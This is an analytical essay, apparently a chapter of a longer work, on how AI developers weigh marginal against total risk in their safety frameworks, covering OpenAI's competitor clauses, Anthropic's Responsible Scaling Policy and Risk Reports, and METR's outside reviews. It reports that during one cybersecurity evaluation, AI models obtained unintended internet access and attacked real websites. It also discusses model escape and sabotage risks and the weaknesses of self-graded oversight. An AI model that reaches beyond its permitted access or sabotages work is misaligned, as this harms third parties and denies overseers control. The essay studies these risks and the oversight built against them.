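If everyone who wants to do harm knows about the weakest model and can easily use it, the careful companies are right that their safeguards prevent nothing. If nobody would switch to that model, relaxing the safeguards quadruples the harm. OpenAI's first condition would then forbid the change, provided the company correctly predicted that people would not switch. Its requirement to stay ahead of the rival would not prevent the change, because 81 per cent still meets it.

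Williams and colleagues question whether people would know about the riskiest model and whether they could always switch to it easily. Someone may already be using a famous model and not realise that an obscure one would be more helpful. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and technical skill. The argument also assumes that using two models together gives no advantage over using one, which they think is unlikely. Models have different strengths, and a person could combine them to do something that neither would make possible alone.

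Switching hardly matters for accidents. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000. At a company with 50 million users, that is 500 people. If a company with 200 million users lowers its standards to match, another 2,000 people receive such advice. The argument that the harm is already available fails here, because those people were not looking for it. But most such harm falls outside the framework clauses, which concern catastrophes. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards only in the tracked area where the rival has a dangerous model, so the example is a better objection to the general principle than to OpenAI's version of it.

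If the danger is that a model escapes human control, a second poorly protected model adds a second chance of escape. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse, which would raise the total risk further.

Cost may be the real reason for some of these clauses. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them while its rivals don't may lose customers. But no company gives this reason in its framework, and companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and starting early makes future regulation easier to meet. Williams and colleagues report no case in which a company used its clause. Their evidence is the wording of the policies and the incentives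 behind it, so it is weaker than the measurements from Gujarat.

### The argument about smaller steps

Other critics reject marginal risk altogether. One example is *Marginal risk is BS*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter *The Real AI*. David Krueger, an AI researcher who links to the newsletter in a forum profile, very probably wrote it.

The post begins with a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make this acceptable. Williams and colleagues mention that people in biosecurity do sometimes reason that one more laboratory may seem to add fairly little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories work under strict official oversight.

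A more practical objection is that a developer can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps. If the limit is 1 percentage point of added risk per release, a model that adds 5 points fails. The company can instead release six models, each adding about 0.8 points over the previous one, and add about the same risk by the same date. The half-size projects work the same way, but AI developers already release models in frequent small steps, so they don't need to split anything on purpose. A limit on how fast risk may rise would solve this for one company, though the author had not seen anyone propose one. It would still have to cover the whole industry, since ten companies that each add 1 point a month add 10 points a month between them.

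The author also argued that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is a high probability of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

A commenter showed that this arithmetic can be badly wrong. Suppose each developer independently has an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligent system capable of killing everyone. Each system has a 10 per cent chance of being safe enough, and the first one built determines the outcome. With n developers, the risk of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9.

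| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. The author accepted the correction and replied, correctly, that the original estimate works better when the risk is small. If three developers each carry an independent 1 per cent risk, the total is 2.97 per cent and the last developer adds almost exactly a third of it. The author also pointed out that developers use similar technology, so their failures are likely to be correlated, which changes the calculation again.

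The commenter's figures correct the post but strengthen its conclusion. All three developers are identical, so each could truthfully report that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. The three reductions add up to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28 per cent and would fall to zero if all three stopped. A regulator who allowed any increment below 3 points would approve all three if each developer could assume that the other two would continue. The commenter acknowledged that this calculation leaves out possible coordination.

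Someone else objected that the post attacks an argument few developers make. In this view, people who build advanced AI justify their work by the belief that their participation improves the odds, not by the claim that they add little risk. The author replied that the post's target was the role of marginal risk in policy, not anyone's personal reasons. Still, as the objection suggests, the tables omit the possibility that a careful developer could have negative marginal risk if it displaced a careless one. A company claiming this would again be judging itself against its rivals.

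### Where the comparison with mines breaks down

Dozens of mines could share the caribou's range, but ten companies or fewer build the most advanced AI models. In the earlier example of collective action, each of ten parties lost by paying 100 for a measure that prevented harm worth 300. With three parties, each would break even, because its share of the prevented harm would be worth 100. With two, each would gain 50 even if the other did nothing. But this assumes that the developers suffer all the harm themselves. If most of it falls on the public, as it would in a cyberattack on a hospital, having fewer companies doesn't give each one much more reason to pay for prevention.

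A small number of companies can more easily watch one another and reach an agreement. AI developers also meet the same competitors with every release, whereas a mining company may apply for one mine in a valley and never return. A developer that relaxes its safeguards this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year, which gives it a reason not to. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, which would help rivals notice it. But rivals would also learn from the announcement that they could invoke their own clauses, and Williams and colleagues fear that a single defector could lower standards across the industry.

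*Marginal risk is BS* suggests that cooperation might be easier if the danger were extreme. If one project alone carried a large risk of extinction, even its own developer should not want to go first. Each company would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the others to do so. Reliable information might be enough for them to cooperate, whereas the ten parties in the earlier example needed an enforceable agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, together with government intervention, to keep the pace of progress in line with safety. This proposal doesn't show that any company has slowed down.

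AI developers have a weaker claim than mining companies that somebody checks their work. A regulator can still refuse the copper mine. At OpenAI, company leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, receive its recommendations and make the final decision themselves. They can also decide without the group. The company's board can reverse their decisions, which is a real check but an internal one. The nearest environmental equivalent is the Flemish municipalities that used to decide whether their own projects needed a full assessment. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish more, although the European code of practice seems to let them compare their security with that of open models, according to Williams and colleagues. It is unclear whether the code also allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

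Environmental rules and AI frameworks can also have opposite responses to high existing risk. In British Columbia, higher existing risk calls for more mitigation and more conservative approaches. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's dangerous model raises the existing risk, which may justify fewer safeguards.

Either response can be correct, depending on how harm rises as models accumulate. If a rival has already released everything an attacker needs, another company's safeguards prevent little harm, just as a fish ladder on one of ten dams helps few fish. But if an attack has four difficult stages and the rival's model helps with only three, the fourth becomes the only obstacle left. A company whose model could help with that stage then has more reason to keep its safeguards than it had before the rival's release, when an attacker with its help would still have been stuck on the other three.

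## Can reporting total risk and outside review correct an AI developer's own assessment?

A developer that reports only its own increment could also report the total and let outsiders check both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised some reporting of total risk and some outside review in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy explicitly addresses the case where total risk is high and the company's own share looks small. Promises like these could change who judges the risk, which baseline they use, or whether anybody adds up the increments, but changing one of these may not change the others.

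### How the clause on competitors changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, though it would also press the US government to regulate. The policy's changelog lists no change to this clause in the two revisions of 2025.

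Anthropic opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that a clause in a footnote made every commitment conditional in principle.

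In February 2026 the company replaced the whole document with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) said would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises on its own to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, a recommendation it "cannot commit to following" alone.

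Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with a comparable model can make such an argument, it promises to match them. If the race is close and one competitor is careless, it makes no promise to delay.

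### Would stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

Suppose three developers each create a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the risks add up. If one of them stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6 per cent to 4. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the risk from the other two rises by more than 2 percentage points in total. Their risk could rise because they no longer have a careful competitor to copy, but they might also slow down because they have one less rival to beat. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either effect, so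 a reader can't tell which is larger.

Anthropic is in effect claiming a negative marginal risk. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted governments to solve the problem. They add that if regulation is the only real solution, Anthropic should be lobbying for it harder than it is.

### What the company must do when its share looks small

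Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and the riskier of its internal ones. This makes a series of small releases harder to overlook, because ten modest updates appear in the same assessment. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and acknowledge when it considers that risk significant, even if Anthropic's marginal contribution to it is limited.

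Anthropic has further duties if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its share of that risk is small. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

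If the argument about Anthropic's small share plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

| Situation | Who approves the report | Is outside review compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| Small share plays a major role | Board and trust as well | No |
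| Report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated research threshold | As above, depending on the argument | Yes |
| Trust asks for a review | As above, depending on the argument | Yes, but it can be private |

The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, carries out the policy and interprets it, and Anthropic's own experts draft the report. So the company decides whether the risk across the industry is high, and the stricter procedure never starts if it decides the risk is low. The copper company's consultants had the same power, since they considered cumulative effects on the caribou only if they first predicted a residual effect.

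Anthropic can reach that conclusion honestly and still be wrong, because it has to judge its competitors' models with little access to them. But a company that wants to avoid a board vote has one more reason to prefer a low estimate of total risk.

The policy does better on baselines. One of its thresholds concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic judges this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which is close to the pre-AI baseline that Alaga and Chen described.

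When outside review is compulsory, the reviewer receives an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers assess the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check that it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

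### Candour and self-grading

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work, so the company had a reason not to declare it. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". Williams and Freund think it is better to be open about the constraints, and they value the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer publishes in such a structured way.

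Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which they describe as grading its own homework. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to do outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

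Since their article, Anthropic has given outsiders a little more power. In April, the trust gained the right to request reviews and approve reviewers, according to the list of revisions on the policy's web page (Anthropic 2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust didn't request a review of the August report. Anthropic had parts of it reviewed anyway.

### What METR found in the February report

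METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, in AI or other fields, was very low. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model covered.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had found that people's confidence in their answers to such questions doesn't match how often they are right. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

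METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR had found in its own tests that the model could not do such work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a major field. The outside review therefore corrected the argument without changing the rating. That correction is still useful, because a company that reaches the right answer from a weak survey could use the same kind of survey next time and get the wrong answer.

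Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR wrote a second review, expecting the public version to include those changes. This updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

### The August report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers its models as of 15 July. These include Model 2, an internal system that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that staff used heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

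Anthropic raised its rating of the absolute risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with extensive access might sabotage something important. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and attacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

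*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the rating for automated research as "low", though held with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests had become so easy that they could not distinguish between its newer models.

The third threat was chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. For eleven months from May 2025, those filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February the company had rated the risk from known types of weapon as very low, without realising that the filters were off for these users. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

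February's error came from the report writers' sincere belief that a safeguard was working everywhere, not from a slanted argument. An outside reviewer who read only the report would have believed the same. Somebody had to check the filters themselves to find the gap, just as the engineering colleges in Gujarat went back to the chimneys. However, Anthropic published the mistake when it could perhaps have kept quiet, and thezvi takes this as a sign that the reports are more candid than expected.

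The three threats do not include cyberattacks, even though incidents in cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise a rating. thezvi finds this odd. The omission also means the report's total leaves out a class of harm.

thezvi welcomes the fact that Anthropic discusses both absolute and marginal risk, but also notes that terms such as "low" have no strict definition. This makes the ratings hard to add up. Suppose "low" means a yearly chance of catastrophe somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Five developers each assess three threats, and all fifteen ratings come back "low". If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is between 1.5 and 14 per cent. A reader of the five reports would see the same word fifteen times and could not tell which end of that range was closer to the truth.

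### A threshold measured two ways

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year. A doubled pace would fit two such years of progress into one, making training 81 times as effective.

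Anthropic revised this test on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. Suppose research would have slowed by half because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools restored its old pace. Research would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than in the past. Anthropic made clear that this would not meet the threshold, which requires a doubling on both comparisons.

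This is defensible, because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, and steady progress may continue at the same rate. But it means that a large contribution from AI can go uncounted when something else offsets it. thezvi thinks companies should need much stronger reasons than they do now to change their rules when they may be about to cross a threshold.

METR then reviewed the August section on automated research with far more access than most outsiders get, including a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*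 (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, training would become about 76 times as effective in a year, compared with the 81 times needed for a factor of 2. Anthropic's statement was true but could still have given readers the wrong impression. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

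Outside readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That reason is serious, because publishing evidence that helped competitors could increase the total risk that the report is about. But the redaction also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

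The terms of review also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms, readers of a favourable review cannot know whether the developer would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published. METR's later reviews had better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

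### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the expected progress of the company's research.

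This supports Williams and Freund's argument that a company will admit more if the admission harms it less. But it is only one case, and the company may also have been candid because companies can be sued for misleading their investors.

The admission may not make outside review compulsory. A redacted report must be reviewed externally if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not identified such a model. The trust could remove the doubt by requesting a review.

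On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had withdrawn its implied promise to pause nine months earlier, though Version 3.4 expressly leaves it free to do so. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and this one covers general release, whereas the danger from automated research comes largely from models that developers use internally.

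### What governments require

A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did four times between April and July 2026. It cannot rewrite the law.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, lets them do less work on a new model that is at least about as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about it to make the comparison, which is easiest with its own earlier models. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but can be excused if the new model is similar enough to the reference model or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

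This is a better baseline than a rival's dangerous model, because somebody has to have judged the reference model acceptable or at least let it onto the market. But this baseline doesn't limit the number of models.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits depends on what the auditors check and who chooses them. Auditors who only confirm that a company followed its own framework will accept whatever baseline the framework contains. If developers can choose their own auditors, the experience of Gujarat suggests that some will find a lenient firm.

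Neither measure requires anyone to add up the risk from different developers, but governments may soon have much of the information needed to do so. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble what companies must already report under California law and the European code. A government office that received such reports from every large developer could compare models that the companies hide from one another, and might notice that several risks rated "low" depended on the same weak safeguard. It would still need numerical estimates that it could combine, and instructions to make these comparisons.
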